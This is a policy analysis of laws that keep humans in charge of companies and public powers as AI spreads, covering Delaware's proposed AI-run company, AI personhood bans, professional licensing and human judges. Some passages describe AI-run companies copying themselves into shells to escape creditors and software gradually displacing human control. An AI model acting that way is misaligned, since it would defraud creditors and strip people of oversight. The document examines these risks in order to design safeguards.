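All three countries also expect directors to do some work. British directors must exercise independent judgement, and a German management board runs the company on its own responsibility. Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. But Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, so shareholders seeking damages from an inattentive director usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith. A director who carelessly relied on a good AI system would seldom risk having to pay.

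Delaware's rule on expert advice is less clear. Directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts have a defence if the advice turns out to be wrong. The statute describes these advisers as persons, so a director who relied directly on an AI system's report might not have the defence, while one who relied on an employee's copy of the same report probably would. This gives companies a reason to have a human pass the AI's reports to the board, but no reason to have that person add anything to them.

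### Ways round the rules

The simplest way to get around a natural-person requirement is to use a nominee, a human director who signs whatever the AI proposes. Nominees long predate AI. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, served as nominee directors of thousands of companies. A British court disqualified one of them, Philip Croshaw, who held more than 1,300 directorships. Working 2,000 hours a year, he could have spent about an hour and a half a year on each company.

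Croshaw's case shows that courts can punish nominees, but also how extensive the practice can become before they do. Courts usually look at a director's conduct after a company fails, so an AI-run company that keeps its accounts in order and pays its creditors might be harder to catch.

Some kinds of business need no human manager. Another company can manage a Delaware limited liability company (LLC), and both members of a British limited liability partnership can be companies. A chain of such firms may lead back to a human, but the law often does not require anyone to check. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners to the federal government.

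Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that a company could operate without owners too. In his scheme, a founder sets up an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a computer system decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The software would not be a legal person, but it would control one that could own property and make contracts.

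The obvious obstacle is that the model LLC statute, which many states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not among the rules that the statute protects from change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading, because the drafters evidently meant a memberless company to end. Scherer's argument seems stronger, especially in Delaware, whose own LLC law dissolves a company with no members unless someone steps in to continue it. But the dispute matters little in practice if a founder can stay on as a passive owner and let the software run everything.

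Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that software could control companies and thought this made AI much more dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that a company gives software an identity it can use to trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human is in charge. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. He also doubted that any government could stop them on its own, because companies can easily move their legal home and states compete for their registration fees.

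AI-run companies might also copy themselves to escape liability. If one owed €5 million after a failed contract, its software could form a second company, transfer the customers and cash to it, and leave the creditors with an empty shell. People already do this, and courts can reverse the transfers and sometimes hold the new company responsible for the old one's debts. But people need time and helpers to set up each shell, while software could set up hundreds and move the money again before the first hearing. Requiring a human director for each company would slow this down only if willing nominees were hard to find.

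### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may create a type of company whose manager must be an AI agent. The project began in July 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop a regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing AI under relaxed rules. Delaware News (2025) lists corporate governance first among the areas the sandbox might cover. A state committee produced a draft bill in June 2026.

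The Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into AI systems, argued for it a month later in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They wrote that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They also argued that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give people who suffer losses someone to sue. In a 2023 essay, Nay had argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company.

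This argument has some merit. An AI agent already manages a shop in San Francisco, and Quinn reports that it sets prices and hires staff. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents were already making transactions and that no one was clearly accountable when they went wrong. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach also thinks existing law leaves an accountability gap, because it assumes that someone can identify the responsible actor and trace the cause of the harm. But a human director would fill part of that gap, so the argument supports registering AI-run businesses more strongly than it supports removing people from them.

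*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from the Delaware General Assembly, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company's business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and the agent could sign contracts, buy and sell property and pay profits to the owner. When Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but did not believe a company would do it.

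An AIC's power to sue may be narrower than its supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. The member chooses the AI agent, provides the capital and can dissolve the company. It owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and must record every action it takes. The member may be a company, and would have to be one in the sandbox, because individuals could not apply. The draft therefore provides for a "member representative", a living person who acts for the member. Applicants must also name a human contact for the state. Neither person has to approve the agent's decisions or know about them.

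The draft requires AI management rather than just allowing it. If an AIC loses its AI agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days. An owner who later wanted people to run the company would have to use a different legal form.

On the other hand, the draft rules out Bayern's memberless company, since an AIC with no member dissolves and its operating agreement cannot override this. The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another, which would prevent the simplest kind of self-copying. But it does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that then becomes the member of a second AIC.

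### The sandbox

Self-copying would be difficult in the sandbox because a committee would have to approve every test. The committee's ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, along with lawyers and people with experience of AI. An applicant would have to show that it could shut the agent down and explain how it would meet its obligations if the test ended early. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, which is a short time to assess an autonomous business, though the period could be extended.

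Applicants could also ask for exemptions from state laws and licensing requirements. The agency responsible for a rule could block an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer-protection law would always apply. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30 months. Officials could suspend a participant or order an AIC to dissolve, and neither decision could be appealed to a court under the state's administrative law.

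Before doing business, an AIC would have to disclose its status, the date the test ends and how to complain. Read literally, the draft allows it to deal only with other organisations, because each test must involve a "counterparty" and the draft's definition of that word excludes individuals. If lawmakers keep this wording, an AIC could sell boilers to a building company but not to a household.

These are serious safeguards for a pilot, but they are part of the sandbox, not the AIC itself. Patibanda-Sanchez told Spotlight Delaware that if the test succeeds, the state wants to move the AIC into its ordinary law. The part of the draft that defines the AIC lets individuals own one and requires only a filed certificate, adequate capital and a registered agent. Without the committee, an AIC's ability to copy itself would be limited mainly by the cost of capital.

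### Who would pay for an AIC's mistakes

The draft mostly protects the member from the AIC's debts, as the owner of any limited company is protected. Suppose an AIC has $3 million in assets when its agent signs contracts that the AIC cannot perform, and customers lose $20 million. The customers would recover $3 million between them. They could not make the member pay by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's agent or instrument, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time.

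The member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the person only should have known the conduct was illegal, so the member could not safely ignore what the agent was doing.

Another clause might remove much of this protection. The member must add money whenever it is needed to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and creditors can enforce this duty. If the minimum were $1 million, the member in the example would owe at least $18 million after the failed contracts. A court might well refuse to read the clause this way, because that would make limited liability nearly worthless. Lawmakers need to say which reading they intend, because owners would have a much stronger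 reason to supervise their agents if they had to cover the AIC's losses.

Critics have focused on who is liable when AI runs a company. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, said there was no overarching plan for the fallout such companies could cause, and David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the aim is to define who is liable. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies, given its position in company law.

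That position also brings Delaware more than $2 billion a year in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company a "huge benefit" to the state's finances, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. This financial incentive is close to LoPucki's worry about states that compete for fees. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points to another conflict of interest: the official who would run the programme proposed it jointly with the founder of the firm that is building it. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

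The public would learn little from the tests while they were running. The AI manager must document every action it takes in a signed record. These records could show exactly what an AI-run company decides and how often its owner intervenes, which would make them one of the best sources on delegation. But the draft exempts records that participants submit to the state from public disclosure. Officials could share them with other agencies, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say they want to test AI-run commerce "in daylight", and lawmakers could further that aim by requiring the committee to publish totals from the records.

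On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, and the governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the Delaware bill. Lawmakers expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

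Argentina's government has proposed a bill to create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run without any shareholders. The Next Web reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) that a human would still be liable for the company's debts. Delaware would instead keep the owner and limit the liability. Argentina's version might give people more influence than Delaware's, even without owners, because anyone who could lose their savings over an AI's contracts would want to read them first.

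### Bans on AI personhood and AI directors

Other states have legislated in the opposite direction by denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since joined them. Idaho and Utah were responding to the rights-of-nature movement as well as to fear of AI. The movement wants rivers and ecosystems to have rights that people can enforce in court, and campaigners in Utah had been proposing legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. Idaho's law also covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's also covers plants, land and bodies of water.

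These bans probably do not prevent AI from running companies, because in Bayern's scheme and in Delaware's, the company is the legal person and the AI only controls it. A state that wants to keep humans in charge has to regulate who can hold the controlling positions.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. These clauses matter more to companies than the proposed ban on marrying an AI, which press coverage focused on. Claggett wanted a human to be liable for any misconduct and hoped to settle AI's legal status before anyone exploited gaps in the law. The bill would not stop a human director from following an AI's advice on everything.

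Even a strict state law might have limited reach, because American courts usually decide questions about a company's management under the law of the state where it was formed. An Ohio court could therefore accept an AI manager for a Delaware company doing business in Ohio, unless Ohio's legislature clearly said otherwise. Only federal legislation, or agreement among the states, would prevent companies from forming in the most permissive state.

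Some researchers think blanket bans on AI personhood are premature because personhood is not all or nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats it as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately to solve particular problems. For example, a state could let people bring claims against an AI system's assets without giving the system a vote or a right to life. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) argues that advanced AI systems with their own goals might be safer if they could own property and make contracts, because they would then have something to lose from conflict with people. Banning every form of personhood would rule out these options before legislators know whether they need them.

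But a legislature can repeal a ban quite easily, whereas AI-run companies would soon have owners, lenders and customers who wanted to keep them. The risk of gradual loss of control is therefore a reason to start with the ban, which is easier to reverse. Another drawback of Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that AI systems that own property and trade on their own account would increase the part of the economy that does not depend on people, even if they never broke a contract.

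The argument for AI directors is more practical. Human directors work part-time, miss things in long board papers and may go easy on executives they know. An AI director could read every invoice. The legal scholar Martin Petrin argued in 2019 that AI would eventually be able to replace human directors, and that a single program might take over the functions of a whole board. If AI already makes the decisions, requiring a human signature may only hide its role, while naming the AI as a director would at least disclose it.

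This is a good argument against nominees, but it justifies removing the requirement only if a board's sole purpose is to make good decisions for the company. A board also decides, within limits, what the company is for, and its members are people who live in the society that the company affects. A record of profits can't show whether an AI director would fill this role well. Companies can get most of the benefits without changing the law by letting an AI read the invoices and report to a human board.

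### Which tasks the law reserves for licensed professionals

Licensing laws require humans more specifically than company law does, because they apply to particular kinds of work. In the United States, states issue most professional licences, and several have recently made the requirement for a human explicit.

| Measure | What it requires or allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's act on health licences | Only people may hold licences or use titles as nurses, physicians or physician assistants | In force since April 2026 |
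| Illinois HB 1806 | Licensed professionals must make therapeutic decisions and talk to clients | Enacted in 2025 |
| Illinois HB 1859 | A qualified person must teach each community-college course | Enacted in 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | AI may not decide, even partly, that an insurer should deny care as medically unnecessary | Enacted in 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates | Enacted in 2025 |
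| US House bill H.R. 238 | AI could prescribe drugs if a state and the federal drug regulator approved it | Bill only |

A law that reserves a licence or title protects patients from a chatbot that calls itself a nurse. Delaware's version, which Morrison Foerster summarises, expressly covers agents powered by AI. Delaware may soon require AI managers for one kind of company while forbidding AI from calling itself a nurse. But a hospital could still give most of a nurse's tasks to software under another name, as long as no other rule required a nurse to perform them.

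In Illinois, HB 1806 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. The ban on conversations probably preserves more human influence than the rule on plans, because a therapist who spends an hour with a client learns things that an AI-drafted plan leaves out. But the law may leave people who cannot find or afford a therapist with no treatment.

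The two Texas laws differ in a similar way. Under SB 1188, a doctor reviews what the AI has written and is prone to defer to it, as reviewers in other fields are. SB 815 keeps AI out of the decision to deny care. Insurers may still use it for administrative work and fraud detection, and to automate approvals, which make up most of their decisions.

Legislatures can relax these requirements as easily as they can tighten them. Utah bans AI personhood, yet in January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could act alone. This may be safe and convenient for a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for ten years. But the doctors' checks were there to establish the system's accuracy, so they would end once it had proved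 accurate, much as airlines stopped carrying flight engineers.

Licensing still has an advantage over most oversight mandates, because licensed professionals will notice and object if a legislature tries to remove the requirement. Their associations, schools and incomes depend on humans doing the work. That interest also makes their arguments less trustworthy, since it can be hard to tell whether a rule protects patients or fees.

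### When a required human only takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blaming the nearest human operator can protect the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems that had confused them.

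A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how the law can divide the blame. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver was partly at fault, because her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job that required people to stay alert for hours while doing nothing, and had done little to check whether drivers stayed alert.

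A required professional can end up in the same position. Many American states required doctors to be involved in denying insurance claims on medical grounds before there were laws about AI. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, a licensed doctor signed off on every denial but, on average, had too little time to read the patient's file.

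In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Like nominee directors, they put their names to a machine's work, but they could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, and nobody made them file the brief unread. It was fair to blame them because they had real control. Such control requires enough information to notice a problem, enough time to act on it, the power to stop the work, and a realistic choice to refuse. A nominee director has the formal power to refuse, but refusing isn't a realistic choice if they know the owner will immediately hire someone more agreeable.

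Liability can lead people to gain control over an AI, as well as punish them for lacking it. A director who might lose her house over contracts an AI made has good reason to demand better records, more time or a higher fee. If she refused to serve without them, the owner would learn that she thought the job too risky. Liability works best when it falls on someone with the power to change the system. Since 2016, Britain's rules for senior bank managers have made named individuals answerable for whole areas of a bank's business, including how it organises its controls. Such a manager could hire more reviewers or withdraw a model. If the law instead punished a clerk who approves 200 of the model's refusals an hour, the bank could replace her without changing the system.

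Engineering offers a model for other licensed work. In most American states, an engineer may seal plans only if she prepared them or had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning she directed and supervised it. She can lose her licence for sealing drawings she merely received, known as plan stamping, even if the structure is sound. A similar rule for AI would punish a doctor who signed denials without examining them, whether or not they were correct. Licensing boards could enforce it by comparing signatures with time records, without having to prove that a patient was harmed.

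Legislatures could also limit how much one person may be responsible for. Texas generally allows a doctor to delegate prescribing to the equivalent of at most seven full-time nurses and physician assistants, and German law bars anyone who already sits on ten companies' supervisory boards from joining another. If each of Delaware's nearly 2.3 million businesses had to have a human manager and nobody could manage more than ten, they would need at least about 230,000 managers. This would limit how fast AI-run companies could copy themselves, because a person would have to agree to manage each new one, but each manager could still accept everything the AI proposed for all ten.

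## Public powers reserved for human decision-makers

States also reserve some of their own powers for people, such as sentencing a defendant or ordering a nuclear strike. A reserved function is a task or power that the law says only humans may exercise. Reserving a decision can keep AI out of it even where AI would decide well, which a duty to review AI's decisions cannot do. How much human control this preserves depends on which step the law reserves, since a judge can make every final ruling and still let software read and weigh the evidence and write the opinion.

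### From human in command to Article 14

In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other groups and advises EU lawmakers, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the committee's opinion, said in a press release, EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, that people should keep technical control and also decide "if, when and how" to use AI and which tasks to transfer to it. The opinion, EESC (2017), also rejected legal personality for robots and AI, partly because it would undermine the preventive effect of liability law.

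An expert group appointed by the European Commission adopted the phrase in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Under its definition, the people in command should consider a system's wider economic and social effects and may decide not to use it in a particular situation.

These definitions and Article 14 of the AI Act assign the decision to different people. Suppose a justice ministry wants AI to draft rulings in every court. In Muller's view, society should first decide whether to transfer that task. Under the expert group's definition, the people in command of the system should consider its effect on the courts as a whole. Under Article 14, a judge must be able to disregard the draft she is given.

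The Act therefore kept the guidelines' power to set a system aside almost unchanged, but not the duty to look at the system's wider effects. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act also doesn't name human autonomy as an aim of oversight, although the guidelines did. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, refer to the guidelines, and *In Principle* finds autonomy there. Recitals can help a court interpret an article, but they cannot create a duty by themselves.

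In Principle also notes that although deployers must assign oversight to competent people, no article expressly requires them to exercise it. It concludes that the duty still exists, because the rules would otherwise defeat their purpose. This is probably right, but it is odd that such a central duty depends on interpretation.

Legislatures can ban uses of AI outright. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a few, including social scoring and predicting from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime. So far the EU has banned uses it considers abusive, and has not used the bans to reserve for people any function that AI might perform well.

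### Judging

The AI Act comes closest to reserving a public power for humans in recital 61. In the Council of the EU's published text, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article repeats this. The articles only class as high-risk any system that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software that anonymises rulings or handles administration is not classed as high-risk.

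The recital bases the high-risk classification on the risks of bias, error and opacity. A government could therefore argue that the case for human judges weakens as AI becomes fairer, more accurate and easier to explain. National law may still require human judges. Germany's constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges.

Italy's 2025 AI law goes further and reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting a ruling. A judge who let software weigh witness evidence and then signed the result would arguably break this law, though she might satisfy recital 61.

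China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AI's results are for reference only, and users can stop using it whenever they like. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The 2022 wording should last better than the EU's, because improvements in AI give nobody a reason to reinterpret it. But it is court policy, which the court could replace without a vote in the legislature.

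Under the same policy, courts are also to develop AI that reviews evidence, finds similar cases and generates legal documents. The court wants high-level AI support throughout the judicial process by 2030. AI may therefore take part in every step that leads to a ruling, as long as a judge makes the ruling.

AI is already speeding up work in some courts. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Their AI system covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation, and dozens more cities will now adopt it. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the average time per case fell from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. Much of the saving may be clerical, so the figures do not show that judges think less about each case. In Hainan province, written judgments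 take 70% less time with AI, according to the University of Oxford's *China* (2025), part of a survey of AI in criminal justice.

American courts have been more cautious and less uniform. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute this to early trouble with risk-assessment tools, concern for due process and judges' autonomy, and the country's decentralised court system.

### Administration

Officials make far more decisions than judges do, and most are routine, so reserving all of them for humans would be very expensive. In Germany, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows a fully automated decision only if a legal rule permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion if the law lets her choose what to do, such as whether to close a dirty restaurant or order it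 to clean up. She has a margin of assessment if she must judge whether a vague term like "suitable" fits a candidate and the courts will largely accept her answer.

It is sensible to reserve discretionary decisions for humans, because these decisions often have no agreed right answer against which to test a machine. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets German broadcasters fully automate notices about the broadcasting fee only where no discretion is involved. According to an official paper from the Bundestag, the federal aviation office could not yet automate its fee notices in 2024, because the fee schedule set a range and an official had to choose an amount within it.

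The aviation case also suggests how such a reservation could shrink. If the government replaced the fee range with a fixed fee, the official would have no choice to make, and a machine could issue the notice without any change to section 35a. Few people would miss discretion over aviation fees, but a ministry could automate decisions on benefits or residence permits by rewriting their rules in the same way, and officials could then no longer treat an unusual case differently.

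Section 35a also restricts only full automation. It does not apply if software proposes every decision and an official confirms each one, even if the official spends only four seconds on each.

Italian courts reached a different rule in disputes about teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to schools, sometimes far from home. The teachers could not find out why. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies may use algorithms, even for discretionary decisions, provided that people can understand the algorithm, it does not discriminate, and it is not the only basis for a decision. The last condition, known as non-exclusivity, requires a human who can check the result and confirm or reject it. It applies even to routine decisions, which German law may let machines make alone, but it requires much less than having a person make the decision.

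In Spain, the legal scholar Juli Ponce Solé and others have argued for a "reserve of humanity", under which only people could exercise discretionary powers. One of their reasons is that good administration needs empathy, which software lacks. Catalan law limits automated decisions to those that follow objective criteria, but Spain's general law on automated administrative action has no such limit, so at the national level the reserve is mainly a doctrine. Empathy may be a weak basis for it, because officials often show little and some people may find a chatbot's replies kinder. A stronger reason is that voters and courts can hold an official to account for a choice that the law left open.

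Austria may move in the opposite direction. A draft law published by the Austrian Parliament would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and in administrative penalty cases. The state could then punish people without an official having looked at the case, though many of these penalties, such as speed camera fines, involve little judgement.

### Nuclear and military decisions

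The case for requiring a human decision seems strongest for nuclear weapons, yet the legal texts are weak. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not prohibit anything or set a penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

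At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it harder for either to deny, but the statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections.

Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included it. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*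 (2026). That phrase could apply to a general who approves every strike or to one who switches on a system and watches it.

A rule that reserves only the launch order for humans can also miss the most important judgement. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. Petrov had no power to order a launch. If software had assessed the warning instead, Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision, but they might have made it after receiving a confident report of an attack. The 2024 understanding covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings that inform it.

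American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons in general, rather than a human in the loop. Kahn (2025) supports this flexibility in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. She argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that militaries can reduce automation bias better through testing, training and doctrine. Commanders remain responsible for what autonomous systems do. But the level of judgment considered "appropriate" can fall as weapons get faster, even if the policy doesn't change.

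### Choosing which powers to reserve

The laws that reserve powers for people developed separately, and no country has a single list of powers that only people may exercise. Agence Europe reported that Muller proposed dividing decisions by risk in 2017, which is one possible criterion for such a list. People would make the high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make the others if a human could explain the reasons for its decisions.

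Risk is a good guide to decisions that might seriously harm someone, but it works poorly for those that shift power. For example, a bill that makes it easier for a government to postpone elections harms nobody on the day it passes. Three more specific criteria would cover both kinds of decision.

Irreversibility matters because a later appeal can't repair the damage. Coercive force matters because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, rulers have always needed people to carry out arrests and fire weapons, and those people can refuse. The power to change the rules matters because whoever holds it can remove all the other protections. This power includes making laws, running elections, appointing senior judges and amending the list of reserved powers.

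| Power | Hard to reverse? | Uses force? | Changes the rules? | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | Yes | Yes | No | Reserve the order, the assessment of warnings and the launch |
| Prison sentence | Partly | Yes | No | Reserve |
| Electoral law | Sometimes | No | Yes | Reserve |
| Asylum | If refused, often | If refused, often | No | Reserve refusals |
| Speeding fine | No | Only if unpaid | No | Automate, with an appeal |
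| Child benefit | Rarely | No | No | Automate approvals |

Such a list would leave most public administration open to AI, so it would do little to limit the number of decisions that people delegate. It would be valuable for protecting functions with a large weight in the formula for human influence, but it would miss some of them. For example, a ministry's advice on how to divide spending between schools and data centres meets none of the criteria, although parliament's vote on the budget arguably counts as changing the rules. The list would also not cover private power, except for natural-person requirements and the tasks that licensing laws reserve for professionals.

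The law must also settle who may amend the list. If ministers could do so by regulation, a government with a backlog of asylum cases could quickly take asylum decisions off the list. Putting the list in the constitution would be much safer, but could force people to keep making decisions that AI had learned to make much better. As a compromise, parliament could add a power by simple majority but need two votes, with a general election in between, to remove one. Sweden uses this two-vote procedure to amend its constitution. Voters would then have a chance to object while the people who do the work were still in their jobs.

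Temporary exemptions need particular care because they can be hard to end. Suppose a government suspends for three years the rule that human judges must decide prison sentences, in order to clear a backlog, and recruits no judges in the meantime. When the exemption expires, there may be too few experienced judges to take the work back, and parliament will probably extend the exemption. A safer exemption would require the courts to keep enough judges practised in sentencing to resume the work.

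### A judge who signs AI-drafted rulings

Even a well-chosen list of reserved powers protects the decision-maker's office but not the work that goes into each decision. Suppose an AI gives a judge a summary of each case, a proposed ruling and full reasons. She may change anything, but she signs 98 of every 100 drafts unchanged. Every ruling is legally hers. But if the summary leaves out a witness's hesitation, she may never learn of it, and if the reasons are well written, it takes her a lot of work to find out whether the opposite ruling could be argued just as convincingly.

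In the United States, law clerks have long written first drafts of many opinions that judges sign, and few people think this gives clerks control of the courts. But each judge has different clerks, with their own views. One AI system might draft for every judge in a country, and a slight bias toward police testimony over defendants' testimony could then skew thousands of rulings in the same direction.

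The order in which the judge and the AI work makes a difference. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen where the judge decides first, AI then writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. This protects the judge from anchoring on a machine's proposal, but Liu and Li warn that it may reinforce her first impression by giving her a fluent argument for what she already believes. An experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence on this.

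Liu and Li expect this order to last however good AI becomes, because responsibility rests with the judge, but that seems optimistic. Responsibility gives her a reason to read the draft, but if her caseload doubles and the system is nearly always right, she also has a reason to ask for its answer before forming her own.

A judge's superiors may also push her to agree with the software. The University of Oxford reports that a court platform in Jiangsu province predicts the sentence in each case and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs by more than a set amount. These warnings could catch a corrupt or careless judge, but none appears when a judge agrees with a wrong prediction. Agreeing therefore becomes the safe choice, particularly if the warnings affect a judge's career.

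A court could take several steps to keep the decision with the judge:

- She hears the parties, reads the main evidence herself, and records her provisional result and the main reason for it before any draft appears.
- The system then drafts the best ruling for each side. She has more to read, but she can see what the case against her own view looks like.
- The court audits a sample of her agreements with the system as well as her departures from it, and other judges carry out the audit.
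- She decides some cases from start to finish without AI, to stay in practice.
- The law limits her caseload.

The limit on caseload may matter most, because the other steps all take time. If hearing the parties and studying the evidence takes at least two and a half hours per case, a judge who works 2,000 hours a year can properly decide at most 800 cases. If a ministry used AI drafting to raise her load to 1,500, she would have 80 minutes for each. She could still sign every ruling, but she would not have time for the hearing and study that make a ruling her own decision.

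Legislators need similar protection, but it is harder to design. A member of parliament who votes on an AI-drafted bill hears no witnesses and often has only hours to read it. Parliaments could require at least one competing draft from a separate team of people and publish which passages of a bill came from AI. Neither step would help much if members asked the model that drafted the bill which draft to support.

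### Slower decisions, human abuse and rival states

Direct human control can make accidents more likely. Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18, a fighter jet that takes off from aircraft carriers by catapult. The US Navy tells its pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer sets the right angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. A law that required direct human control at every moment would make these launches more dangerous. But the pilot still watches the launch, and people still decide whether the jet takes off and what it does next. The law can reserve those decisions for people and leave the stick to the computer. Similarly, a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the law could require people to decide when to switch on an automatic defence and what it may shoot at.

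The main drawback of human work in courts is delay. If Shenzhen's judges had worked at their 2024 pace last year, they would have left about a third of last year's cases undecided. Some of those cases would have involved people waiting for compensation or sitting in detention. This is a strong argument for letting AI do clerical work and perhaps decide small claims if both parties agree. The argument is weaker for prison sentences, because a state that wants both speed and human judgement can hire more judges.

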